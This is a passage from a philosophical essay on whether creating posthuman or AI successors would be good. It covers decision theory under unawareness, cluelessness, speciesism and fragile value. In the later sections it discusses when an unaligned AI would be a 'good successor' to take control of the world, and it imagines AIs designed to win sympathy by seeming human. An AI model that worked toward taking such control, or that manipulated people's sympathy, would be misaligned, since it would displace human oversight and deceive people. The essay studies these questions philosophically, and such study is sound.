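An obvious objection is that Roden's recommendation is reckless. The precautionary principle places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do something that might cause serious public harm. Roden grants that nobody could show in advance that a disconnection would go well, so the principle seems to forbid what he recommends.

Roden replies that the strictest version of the principle is useless because it would forbid every action whose long-term effects are uncertain, including giving up a technology. A more sensible version would require some evidence of danger, even weak evidence, before restricting a line of research. But if disconnection is unpredictable, that evidence will not exist until the technology is almost ready to produce posthumans. In the nineteenth century, nobody could have foreseen that George Boole and Gottlob Frege's work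 on logic would lead to programming languages that changed the world. So Roden thinks that even cautious people must put themselves in a position to recognise the danger.

Suppose a laboratory has reached that position, and one more step would irreversibly release a society of merging minds. Roden's reply may justify the research that brought the laboratory this far, but not the last step. By his own account, the staff know that a disconnection is possible but cannot yet know whether it would be good. If they take the step, they will find out too late to change their decision.

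Their experience could still help others. Roden points out that people who have observed an emergent event can predict further events of the same kind. A second laboratory could learn from the first if its own minds would be similar and humans could still decide such things. But trial and error is a poor way to learn about disconnection, because posthumans by definition no longer need the human network, and nobody could stop them just by withdrawing power or maintenance.

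The earlier abstract makes two stronger claims. The first is that precaution is justified only when we know the worst case, which we do not. Yet it seems reasonable to refuse an irreversible injection of an unknown drug without knowing the worst it could do. The second is that anything less than a commitment to engineering posthumans amounts to rejecting their value without knowing what it is. But people who postpone the decision have not rejected anything, because they can usually create posthumans later, whereas people who have created them cannot return to a world in which they never existed. Roden recognises part of this difficulty in his 2018 paper, where he says that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting our own deliberation.

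### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

A person deciding whether to become posthuman would face an extreme form of a problem that the philosopher L. A. Paul finds in ordinary life. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a first child based on what they think it would be like for them. She compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary does not know what it is like to see red, so she does not know whether seeing it will delight or terrify her.

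Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it also changes something central about the person, such as her deepest preferences. She thinks having a child is usually both. To work out an expected value, a prospective parent needs a value for each outcome. If she cannot know the value of the outcome that matters most to her, she has no basis for any number she assigns to it, even if that number later turns out to be right.

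Special rules for choosing under ignorance do not help. One such rule, maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It does not require probabilities, but a chooser still has to know how bad each outcome is. Paul gives the example of someone deciding whether to try Vegemite for the first time. He can list the outcomes as "delicious" and "disgusting", but he cannot work out from these labels *how* delicious or disgusting it might be.

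Many philosophers disagree with Paul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an example from Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing based on what the experience is like, so her choice is not authentically her own. Authenticity matters less when we choose on behalf of the successors, because the question is whether the result will be good, regardless of who tells us. But nobody has experienced this future yet, so we have no such reports to rely on.

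Paul's own solution is that a person can choose a transformative experience for its *revelatory value*, the value of discovering what it is like, whether good or bad. Villiger (2024) reports in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that few philosophers accept this. One objection is that Paul says the unknown quality of an experience might outweigh everything else at stake, but has not explained why it could not also outweigh the value of discovery. The same objection applies to Roden's interest in finding out what posthumans would be like, because if they turned out to be in constant agony, satisfying our curiosity would do little to make up for it.

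### Putting a value on the unknown

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree with Paul that her examples involve a radical kind of ignorance but deny that this makes rational choice impossible. They describe the prospective parent's ignorance as unawareness, since she cannot list all the experiences she might have.

Her awareness can grow in two ways. She may discover a possibility that was not on her list, such as a kind of tiredness that still lets her function fairly well. Or she may discover that an outcome on her list needs dividing, for instance because how much she enjoys company as a parent depends on how sociable her child is. If she expects such discoveries, she can add a catch-all entry to her decision table for whatever she cannot specify.

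She then needs to give the catch-all a value. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she ask how someone exactly like herself, but more aware, would judge each outcome. Let *f* be an act, *E* an event (which may be the catch-all) and *v* her present value function. Let v₁⁺, v₂⁺, …, v_z⁺ be the value functions she might have once her awareness has grown. Then:

v(f(E)) = P(v₁⁺) × v₁⁺(f(E)) + … + P(v_z⁺) × v_z⁺(f(E))

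In words, the present value of an outcome is the average of the values that her more aware self might give it, weighted by how likely she thinks each of those verdicts is. The formula holds only under certain conditions:

- She is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change.
- She does not expect to revise the probabilities of the events in her table, including the catch-all.
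- The future value functions she considers cover every possibility, and only one of them can turn out to be hers.
- She does not care which of those value functions she ends up with.
- Her present and future values share a scale, so that 10 now means the same as 10 later.

Suppose we must decide whether to create successors. We assign a probability of 0.7 to the outcomes we can describe, and creating successors is worth 10 if one of those occurs. The remaining 0.3 goes to a catch-all for the outcomes we cannot describe. Refraining is worth 5 whatever happens. We think a more aware judge might value creating successors in the catch-all case at 100, 0 or −60, and we consider two estimates of how likely these verdicts are.

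| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a verdict of 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a verdict of 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a verdict of −60 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Value of creating in the catch-all | 2 | −14 |
| Expected value of creating | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Expected value of refraining | 5 | 5 |

On the first estimate, the catch-all is worth 20 − 18 = 2, and creating the successors has an expected value of 7 + 0.6 = 7.6, so we should create them. The second estimate moves 0.1 of probability from the best verdict to the worst. This lowers the value of the catch-all to −14 and the expected value of creating the successors to 2.8, so we should refrain. Moving about 0.054 would have been enough to change the decision, and we know of no reason to prefer either estimate.

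The three verdicts are guesses too. If we replace 100 with 1,000, creating successors comes out far ahead of refraining on both estimates. It is also a simplification to assume that refraining is worth exactly 5 in the catch-all, since a future without successors could also surprise us.

Steele and Stefánsson note that we can use someone's preferences to infer the value she gives the catch-all. Anyone who accepts the other numbers and still prefers to refrain must value creating in the catch-all at less than about −6.7. This shows that her preferences are consistent, but not that she has good reasons for them.

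Steele and Stefánsson look to past experience for reasons to expect good or bad surprises. Economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have suggested that when people interfere with the environment, the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer narrower comparisons. Someone changing careers, for example, might expect some moderately good surprises and some moderately bad ones. Past experience is a sensible guide there, because millions of people have changed careers before. The closest precedent for creating successors may be the emergence of human beings, an example Roden takes from the writer Vernor Vinge. Humans usually think that went well, but other apes might disagree if they could judge it. We cannot use a single case with a disputed outcome to decide whether the worst verdict deserves a probability of 0.3 or 0.4.

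### When the judge has to change

The formula also assumes that the more aware judge is otherwise the same person. This is plausible for someone who acquires a magnetic sense and keeps her old concerns, but much less plausible for a human who must acquire the successors' deepest concern before she can appreciate their lives. Rosati's doubt that an informed judge could appreciate very different lives while remaining one definite person applies here too.

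Steele and Stefánsson reply that if the change would make someone wiser, she has good reason to defer to her future self. If it would turn her into someone she has no reason to trust, she can ignore that self and consider only possible futures in which her awareness grows in an orderly way. They think anyone must have *some* confidence that such growth could happen. But if a good is accessible only to beings whose concerns have changed, orderly growth in awareness may be unable to reach it, and she would then be averaging the judgments of future selves who could not exist.

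We would also need a way to tell wisdom from mere change. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that he may then lose his ideals, and he asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if he does. Once he owns land, he might say that experience has taught him what property is really like, while his younger self would call the change corruption. Pointing out that the older man knows more would not be enough to settle which of them is right.

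The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, much as a society might combine the preferences of its citizens. Paul objects that this treats our future selves like other people. This objection would not apply to the successors, who would be other people. But we would still need to decide how much weight to give their values and how to put them on the same scale as ours.

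Another limitation is that Steele and Stefánsson assume, in a note, that the chooser is interested in how good an outcome would be *for her*. A human who merged with other minds and loved it would learn that merging was good for her, but might not learn whether a galaxy of merging minds would be better than a galaxy of separate ones.

### Cluelessness

The difficulty extends well beyond decisions to create successors. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that the foreseeable consequences of an action are only a tiny part of its total consequences, because even small actions can affect who is born for centuries afterwards. If the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, we seem to have no idea which actions are right. Hilary Greaves later distinguished two forms of this "cluelessness". Helping someone across a road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not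 helping, and since we have no more reason to expect one than the other, we can ignore both possibilities. In harder cases, we have real reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. Creating successors is one of these harder cases, because there are arguments that their lives might contain goods far beyond ours, and similar arguments that they might contain evils far beyond ours.

Anthony DiGiovanni has applied the idea of unawareness to such cases. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, is concerned with impartial altruism, which counts consequences equally wherever and whenever they occur. He argues in three steps:

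1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would assign it a higher expected value.
2. If we understand the possible consequences only very roughly, we have no such reason.
3. We do understand the total consequences of our actions that roughly, partly because there are many we have not thought of.

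He concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. Other values can still guide us, such as honesty and compassion.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces the single expected value of a strategy with a set of values, one for each reasonable way of filling in what we do not know. We may call one strategy better than another only if it does better under every one of these ways. Someone who finds both estimates in the table reasonable should therefore not call creating successors better or worse than refraining, because the value of creating them ranges at least from 2.8 to 7.6, and refraining is worth 5.

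In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* invited objections to his argument. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible.

Some critics say that unknown good and bad consequences should cancel out, since we do not know which are greater. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are greater is different from knowing that they are equal. If we discovered an unforeseen torment in merged minds, we would also change our view about what else we had overlooked, and we could no longer assume that the good and bad were balanced.

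A commenter on *Cluelessness* argues that its conclusion cannot affect anyone's decisions. If we are clueless, it makes no difference what we do, so we may as well act as if we are not. This seems reasonable for someone who already has a best guess. But in the example, we should create successors according to one estimate and refrain according to the other, and assuming that we are not clueless does not help us choose between the estimates.

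*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when our understanding becomes too rough for a best guess to be worth trusting. DiGiovanni answers that this happens when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The boundary will often be blurry, but a best guess is surely not worth trusting if the decision changes when we move a twentieth of the probability, with no evidence for or against moving it.

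*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that the first step concerns the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, and that we may be able to work out this verdict indirectly. We can do so in some comparisons. For example, we can expect that a wiser judge would want the successors spared pointless agony, without imagining every detail of their lives. It is much harder to infer whether she would want them to exist at all.

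### Three ways to proceed

One response is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni calls this "bracketing" and says it arguably favours work whose benefits arrive soon. Bracketing is reasonable when the unknown consequences are distant side effects. For example, a hospital deciding how to spend its budget can ignore the possibility that its choice will alter the ancestry of some far-off civilisation.

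However, if we bracket the catch-all in the example, creating successors is worth 10 and refraining is worth 5. Surprisingly, we should then take the irreversible step *because* we have ignored the part we do not understand. That part is also the main consequence of creating unfamiliar minds, namely their existence, rather than a side effect. Setting it aside would be what Roden calls discounting.

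Another response is to explore by small steps. After each small change, someone remembers the earlier condition, still has most of the concerns they had then, and can report on the new condition. Such a person is close to the more aware judge Steele and Stefánsson describe. People could also gather a series of precedents, a better basis for probabilities than the single case of human evolution.

But small steps can add up. Villiger reports that Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd extend Paul's idea to "cumulative" transformations, in which no single experience changes a person much but the whole series does. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of love, which may begin with a smile and a cup of coffee and lead, decades later, to a way of living that neither person could have imagined. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the concerns it inherits. After a hundred generations, about 37% of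 the original concerns remain, and after a thousand, almost none. Every generation might approve of the latest step, even though the first would have been appalled by the result. Later generations could guard against this by comparing themselves with the first generation as well as the previous one, but only while they still understood what the first cared about.

The remaining option is to wait and keep both possibilities open. Suppose that by waiting we would learn, before having to choose, whether we were in the describable case and, if not, what the more aware judge's verdict would be. We would then create successors if doing so was worth 10 or 100, and refrain if it was worth 0 or −60. On the first estimate, waiting has an expected value of 7 + 0.3 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5) = 14.2, compared with 7.6 for creating the successors now. On the second, it has an expected value of 11.35, compared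 with 5 for refraining for good. Waiting is therefore the best policy on both estimates if the delay itself lowers the expected value by less than about 6.3, so we do not have to decide which estimate is right.

This is a strong argument for delay, but it works only if we can learn the answer without first creating the successors, which Roden thinks is impossible. If he is right, waiting alone would leave us as ignorant as before. Small, reversible experiments with minds slightly unlike our own might teach us part of the answer, so the case for waiting is strongest when people use the time to explore. Waiting has a catch-all too, because while one group hesitates, another may create successors with less care, or a disaster may destroy the ability to create them at all. DiGiovanni mentions that some people think his argument does not apply to saving resources until we know more. But his conclusion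 covers every pair of actions, so anyone who accepts it must also doubt that waiting is better on impartial grounds.

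## Is it reasonable to prefer a future that resembles us?

DiGiovanni's conclusion covers only impartial reasons, so people might still prefer the human future because it is *theirs*. Parents put their own children first without claiming they are better than other children. If people may favour humanity in the same way, they can choose the human future without working out whether the successor future would be better.

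### Loyalty to our own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends this kind of preference in *The Human Prejudice*. His main premise is that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. Someone who favours human beings can therefore say that they are "more important to us" without claiming that they matter more than other creatures in some absolute sense. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware they are.

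Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams answers that racists who have to justify themselves usually look for a further reason, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to be a reason by itself. He doubts that pointing to human language and culture would add anything, since insects are amazing too. He thinks our belief that culture matters more expresses the same preference for human beings.

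Williams then imagines an invasion by aliens who, as Grau explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), are wiser and better than we are and conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. Williams suspects that philosophers who base moral standing on rationality or self-awareness might collaborate with the aliens. He thinks the rest of us could resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might resist a conqueror who wanted to absorb its culture. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) argues that truly moral aliens would leave us alone. It accepts that Williams's question, "Which side are you on?", would be the only one left if malevolent aliens attacked anyway.

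Julian Savulescu, who believes that we have duties to posthumans, rejects Williams's defence. According to Grau, he points out that racists could treat race as a basic reason in the same way, without ever trying to justify it, and they would still be prejudiced. Savulescu also considers species membership arbitrary. He says his side doesn't need a cosmic point of view, because it can appeal to things like the badness of suffering. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it could have been otherwise.

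Savulescu is surely right that a preference isn't justified just because it is basic. His appeal to suffering is also fairly well supported, since realists and antirealists can both accept that a state is usually bad for a mind that recoils from it. But this does not rule out loyalty to humanity, because someone can favour humanity and still count a successor's agony against a future.

But the invasion is a poor guide to choosing between futures, because the invaders threaten people who already exist. If the last humans instead decided not to have children, and successors inherited the empty planet, nobody would have attacked anyone. It is much less clear that loyalty would oblige people to keep the species going in that case.

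We also can't use loyalty to judge which future is *better*. Two parents at a fire can each rescue their own child first without thinking the other is wrong to do the same. The successors could be just as loyal to their own kind. Williams's argument may show that it is reasonable to prefer the human future, but it doesn't establish how good either future would be.

### Keeping what we have

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something somewhat better. His premise is that we value particular things, not just the amount of value they contain. Someone who loves an old church may refuse to swap it for a slightly finer one, and that doesn't seem to be a mistake.

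This argument has the unusual advantage of requiring little knowledge of the replacement. We could want to keep human music and friendship because they are valuable and already exist, whatever the successors would have instead. But Cohen did not think this reason outweighs every other. If the successors' future might be a thousand times better, we would want to know whether it is, so our ignorance would matter again. The argument also favors keeping whatever happens to exist. Once a society of merging minds had lasted for a century, the same argument would be a reason not to replace them with humans.

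The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers another argument for continuity. He asks you to imagine that you will live a life of normal length, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects that most people would find this deeply distressing and that much of what they do would seem less worthwhile to them. A scientist might see little point in starting work on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop. Scheffler concludes that what we value in our own lives depends heavily on other people living after us. He also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last.

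The scientist might find successors who dropped every human project no more consoling than the asteroid, but she might be satisfied if they turned her research into something she could not follow. Scheffler's argument therefore favours successors who share our concerns, whatever their bodies are like. It is most convincing about the next few generations, since few people would give up medicine on learning that nobody will care about it in a million years. A chain of generations, each valuing the work of the one before, might satisfy everyone in it, even if the last had almost nothing in common with the first.

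In *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the EA Forum, the writer goes further and values other beings' experiences only to the extent that they resemble human experience. The writer fears that we would otherwise have to count anything that achieves its goal as happy, including an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make paperclips. The writer also suggests, more tentatively, that consciousness itself might be similarity to one's own mind, and reluctantly accepts that this would make a person on another continent slightly less conscious than a neighbour.

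A commenter on the post imagines aliens who know how being stabbed feels but have never felt anything like being burned or drowned. If they valued only experiences like their own, they would try to prevent stabbings but see no reason to save humans from fires. The post's writer had already said that nobody could show similar aliens to be objectively wrong. But a person in a fire is desperate to escape, whether or not the aliens have felt anything similar. Resemblance helps us recognise what is good or bad for another mind, but the example gives us strong reason to doubt that it does more than that.

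### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky does not ask the future to resemble the present. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, welcomes the idea of a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share. But he thinks such a civilisation will exist only if it inherits human values in detail, and that any other future "will contain almost nothing of worth". His argument runs roughly as follows:

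1. Human values have many parts, and the loss of just one of the crucial parts would make the future worthless.
2. Evolution happened to give humans these values, and most possible minds would not have them.
3. Valuable things come into existence because minds that value them act to create them.
4. So a future shaped by minds without human values would contain almost nothing valuable.

Yudkowsky supports the first step with examples. A mind that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience forever. Another might care about the feeling of having helped a friend or made a discovery, but not about actually doing either. A third might make real discoveries but not value experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

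The mind that repeats a single experience is much like the basker, and the one that never enjoys its discoveries is much like the planner. A hedonist could consider the first future very good, and a desire theorist could say the same of the second. A pluralist who adds goods together would say that each future has lost something important but kept a great deal. To conclude that it has lost everything, she would have to multiply the goods instead, so that a zero for any one of them makes the total zero.

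Human beings are a counterexample to the third step as stated. Natural selection does not value anything, yet it produced animals that play and people who write music. Yudkowsky could answer that a very powerful mind would leave little to chance, because it would use all the matter it could reach for its own purposes. Good things would then be less likely to arise by accident, but such a mind might still be conscious, or create conscious workers because they were useful.

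An AI is "unaligned" if it does not share the aims of the people who made it. Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people expect little value from such AIs because they picture the stereotypical machine that maximises paperclips. His evidence for what people picture, a poll he ran on Twitter, is weak. But his point is reasonable, since we can learn little from a single vivid example about the range of minds that people might build.

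The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that arguments that value is fragile also apply among humans. If a future that satisfies one agent's values as fully as possible is worth very little to an agent with slightly different values, then a future designed around your neighbour's considered values might be almost worthless to you, unless the two of you had made a trade. So either value is less fragile than Yudkowsky believes, or it is not enough for the future to inherit "human values", because humans do not all have the same ones.

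### Shaped by us but unlike us

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who have worked with Yudkowsky, agree that human values have to shape the future, but they expect the best future to look unrecognisably alien. They hope for new kinds of minds with new desires and joys, whose values would baffle us the way children have always baffled their parents. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares says he would be thrilled by AIs that cared about sentient beings everywhere, "however alien they may be", but believes this hope is "wholly at risk".

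Soares and Bensinger argue that concern for alien minds is itself a human value. Humans might grow fond of a species of intelligent ants that would happily kill them and lay eggs in their corpses, but the ants need not care about humans in return. Someone who gave up human values to be open-minded would also give up the value that made her open-minded. This is a good reply to the charge that preferring human values is narrow. But little follows from the premise that our standards come from us, since Williams uses a version of it to defend loyalty to human beings, while Soares and Bensinger use it to defend concern for every sentient creature.

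They think that evolved aliens would probably do something better with the universe than an unaligned AI would, because similar pressures would have shaped the aliens' values and ours. Even consciousness might not be essential, since they find it plausible that humans, on reflection, would rather share the universe with crystal formations that feel nothing but have a fascinating history and culture than never meet any aliens.

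*Losing the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, predicts that a future shaped by such an AI would probably be "an empty place", partly because they doubt anyone would be there to enjoy it. Soares has estimated that if hundreds of superintelligent AIs were built at random, there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He says he has not set out the theory of consciousness behind this figure. Researchers disagree even about whether existing systems are conscious, so it is hard to rely much on his estimate.

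Shaping an alien future might be difficult even with a cooperative AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that it would be hard to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. If the best future contains goods we have no concepts for, we could only ask for a process that might discover them.

### When would a stranger be a worthy successor?

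*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* examines a 2018 post in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see take our place. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, that gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

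Christiano separates two questions that compassionate people may confuse: whether an AI's own welfare matters, and whether we should be happy with what it would do. An AI could be a moral patient and still fill the galaxy with something worthless. People who imagine AIs as our children picture them spreading through space and making strange art, but Christiano thinks it is just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading and maximising some equivalent of profit.

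Christiano nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, partly because of the golden rule. Suppose that people simulated the evolution of life on a computer until it produced a civilisation, and then handed the real world over to that civilisation. If every civilisation in the universe did the same, they would in effect be swapping worlds, which seems better than each of them running a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit this by accepting a new world without giving up their own. To prevent this, he proposes handing over control only to a simulated civilisation that would have done the same for others.

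Christiano admits that this plan is wildly impractical. It is still interesting because it judges the strangers by whether they would treat others as we would want them to treat us. They could meet that standard without sharing our tastes or our form. But a civilisation can be generous and still care about nothing worthwhile, so the golden rule may help us judge what is fair to the strangers but not how good their future would be. In the post, Christiano guessed that the value of unaligned AIs' own flourishing might make up for a quarter of what we would lose by building them. He added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. He therefore prefers an aligned AI, which would leave people time to think.

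### Can its history justify a future?

The commenter kh compares two futures in *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, on the forum LessWrong. In one, alien AIs quickly replace everyone remotely human. In the other, humanity spends a million years growing into beings the size of galaxies. Videos of either future would make little sense to us, and both might look meaningless. Leaving aside what happens in the near term, kh asks whether we have any reason to prefer the future that grew out of us.

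kh thinks we do. Some of our projects, such as understanding the world and forming friendships, would continue in the human future, although they would have grown into something very strange. We also care to some extent about our own ways of thinking guiding what happens. Most importantly, kh expects those ways of thinking to get things *right*, or at least more right than the alternatives, and so to lead people to projects that really are profound.

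The last two reasons give history different roles. To separate them, suppose that after a million years the two futures contained exactly the same beings, with the same experiences and projects. We might still prefer the one that humans had grown into, much as people prefer an original painting to a perfect copy. This preference concerns where the future came from, like Cohen's attachment to existing things, and it seems reasonable. But it would be odd to call one future magnificent and the other worthless when their inhabitants could not tell them apart.

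If history is evidence, it can support a much larger difference, because we are then using it to predict contents that we cannot judge directly. But a long history of careful decisions is reassuring only if something tends to bring people back after they go wrong. Suppose that a civilisation has a 0.1% chance each century of losing track of what is valuable. If it can never recover, its chance of still being on track after a million years is about one in 22,000. If it has a 1% chance per century of recovering after it goes wrong, its chance of being on track is about 91%.

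kh gives us some reason to doubt this. If you spent a million years thinking in isolation, kh expects that you would probably find the human future rather empty compared with what it could have been. Other versions of you, starting from the same point and thinking separately, would seem silly to one another as well. kh compares this to a child who could become either a mathematician or a composer and would in each case consider the other path much worse.

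A pluralist can say that both careers are excellent and that the composer is mistaken about mathematics. The many versions of you might likewise all have found something valuable. But if only one view of value is correct and the versions disagree about it, most of them are mistaken, even though they started with human values and thought carefully.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises three difficulties for attempts to avoid this problem by appealing to what we would value under ideal conditions. The first is indeterminacy, as in Velleman's objection. The second is circularity, because choosing the right way to idealize seems to require values that we already trust. The third is what Carlsmith calls passivity. We can't just wait to learn our values from an ideal self, because we have to decide partly for ourselves who to become. If he is right, a million years of growth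 would be one of several paths, we would share responsibility for choosing it, and it would not reveal what we had valued all along.

The alien AIs' ancestors might also have thought carefully for a million years, criticised one another and corrected many mistakes. The two histories would then differ mainly in where they began. If value depends on our attitudes, a human starting point is an obvious advantage by our standard. A realist needs a further reason to think that humans started closer to the truth, and Street's argument about evolution makes such a reason hard to find.

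History can also help even a realist judge a future. kh suggests that a fair judge of the human future would go through its decisions in the order people made them, learning the arguments and perhaps trying some of the experiences. She could then object to a particular decision instead of reacting to a baffling final result. She might change a great deal along the way, so her verdict would be open to doubt, but she would have a better basis for it than someone who had only watched the video.

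### Successors built to approve

The inhabitants of both futures might insist that their lives are wonderful. kh does not think an outside judge has to defer to them, even if one of them is a version of herself. Their testimony could still be evidence, but only if they would be less likely to say this when their lives were bad.

Suppose we think there is an even chance that the successors' lives are good. If they would approve of good lives 90% of the time and of bad ones 30% of the time, their approval should raise our confidence to 75%. If engineers had made them certain to approve of any life, our confidence should stay at 50%. Now suppose we think there is an 80% chance that engineers did this. Approval is then 98% likely if the successors' lives are good and 86% likely if they are bad, so our confidence should rise only to about 53%.

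Christiano worries about a similar problem. He expects people will be able to design AIs to attract sympathy, and he imagines a PepsiCo-like AI that is much better than humans at seeming human. Anyone who doubted that it deserved control would look like a monster. In that case, the successors' eloquence about their projects would be better evidence of their designers' skill than of the projects' value.

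Engineering the successors makes their approval less reliable as evidence, but a hedonist will still count any pleasure they actually feel, whoever designed it. A desire theorist faces a harder question, because the engineers may have created the desires whose satisfaction is supposed to make the successors' lives good. She could count only desires that would survive if the successors learned how and why they came to have them, but engineers could also build minds whose desires survived that discovery.

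Humans are partly in the same position, because evolution, parents and teachers shaped our values. If approval counted for nothing whenever something had caused it, human approval of human life would count for nothing too. Our approval is informative because it varies. People who value their lives still complain about pain, loneliness and prison, and they sometimes reject the values they grew up with.

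We could look for the same variation in successors. If they approve of some conditions and complain about others, and can criticise their designers without losing the ability to do so, their approval is some evidence. It is weaker evidence about their deepest concern if no successor has ever been able to question that concern.

The same test applies to a future made by humanity's descendants. Each generation would be tempted to create descendants who admired its choices, and after a million years everyone might approve of everything that had happened. Their approval would be good evidence that the future was good only if each generation had left the next one able to disagree.
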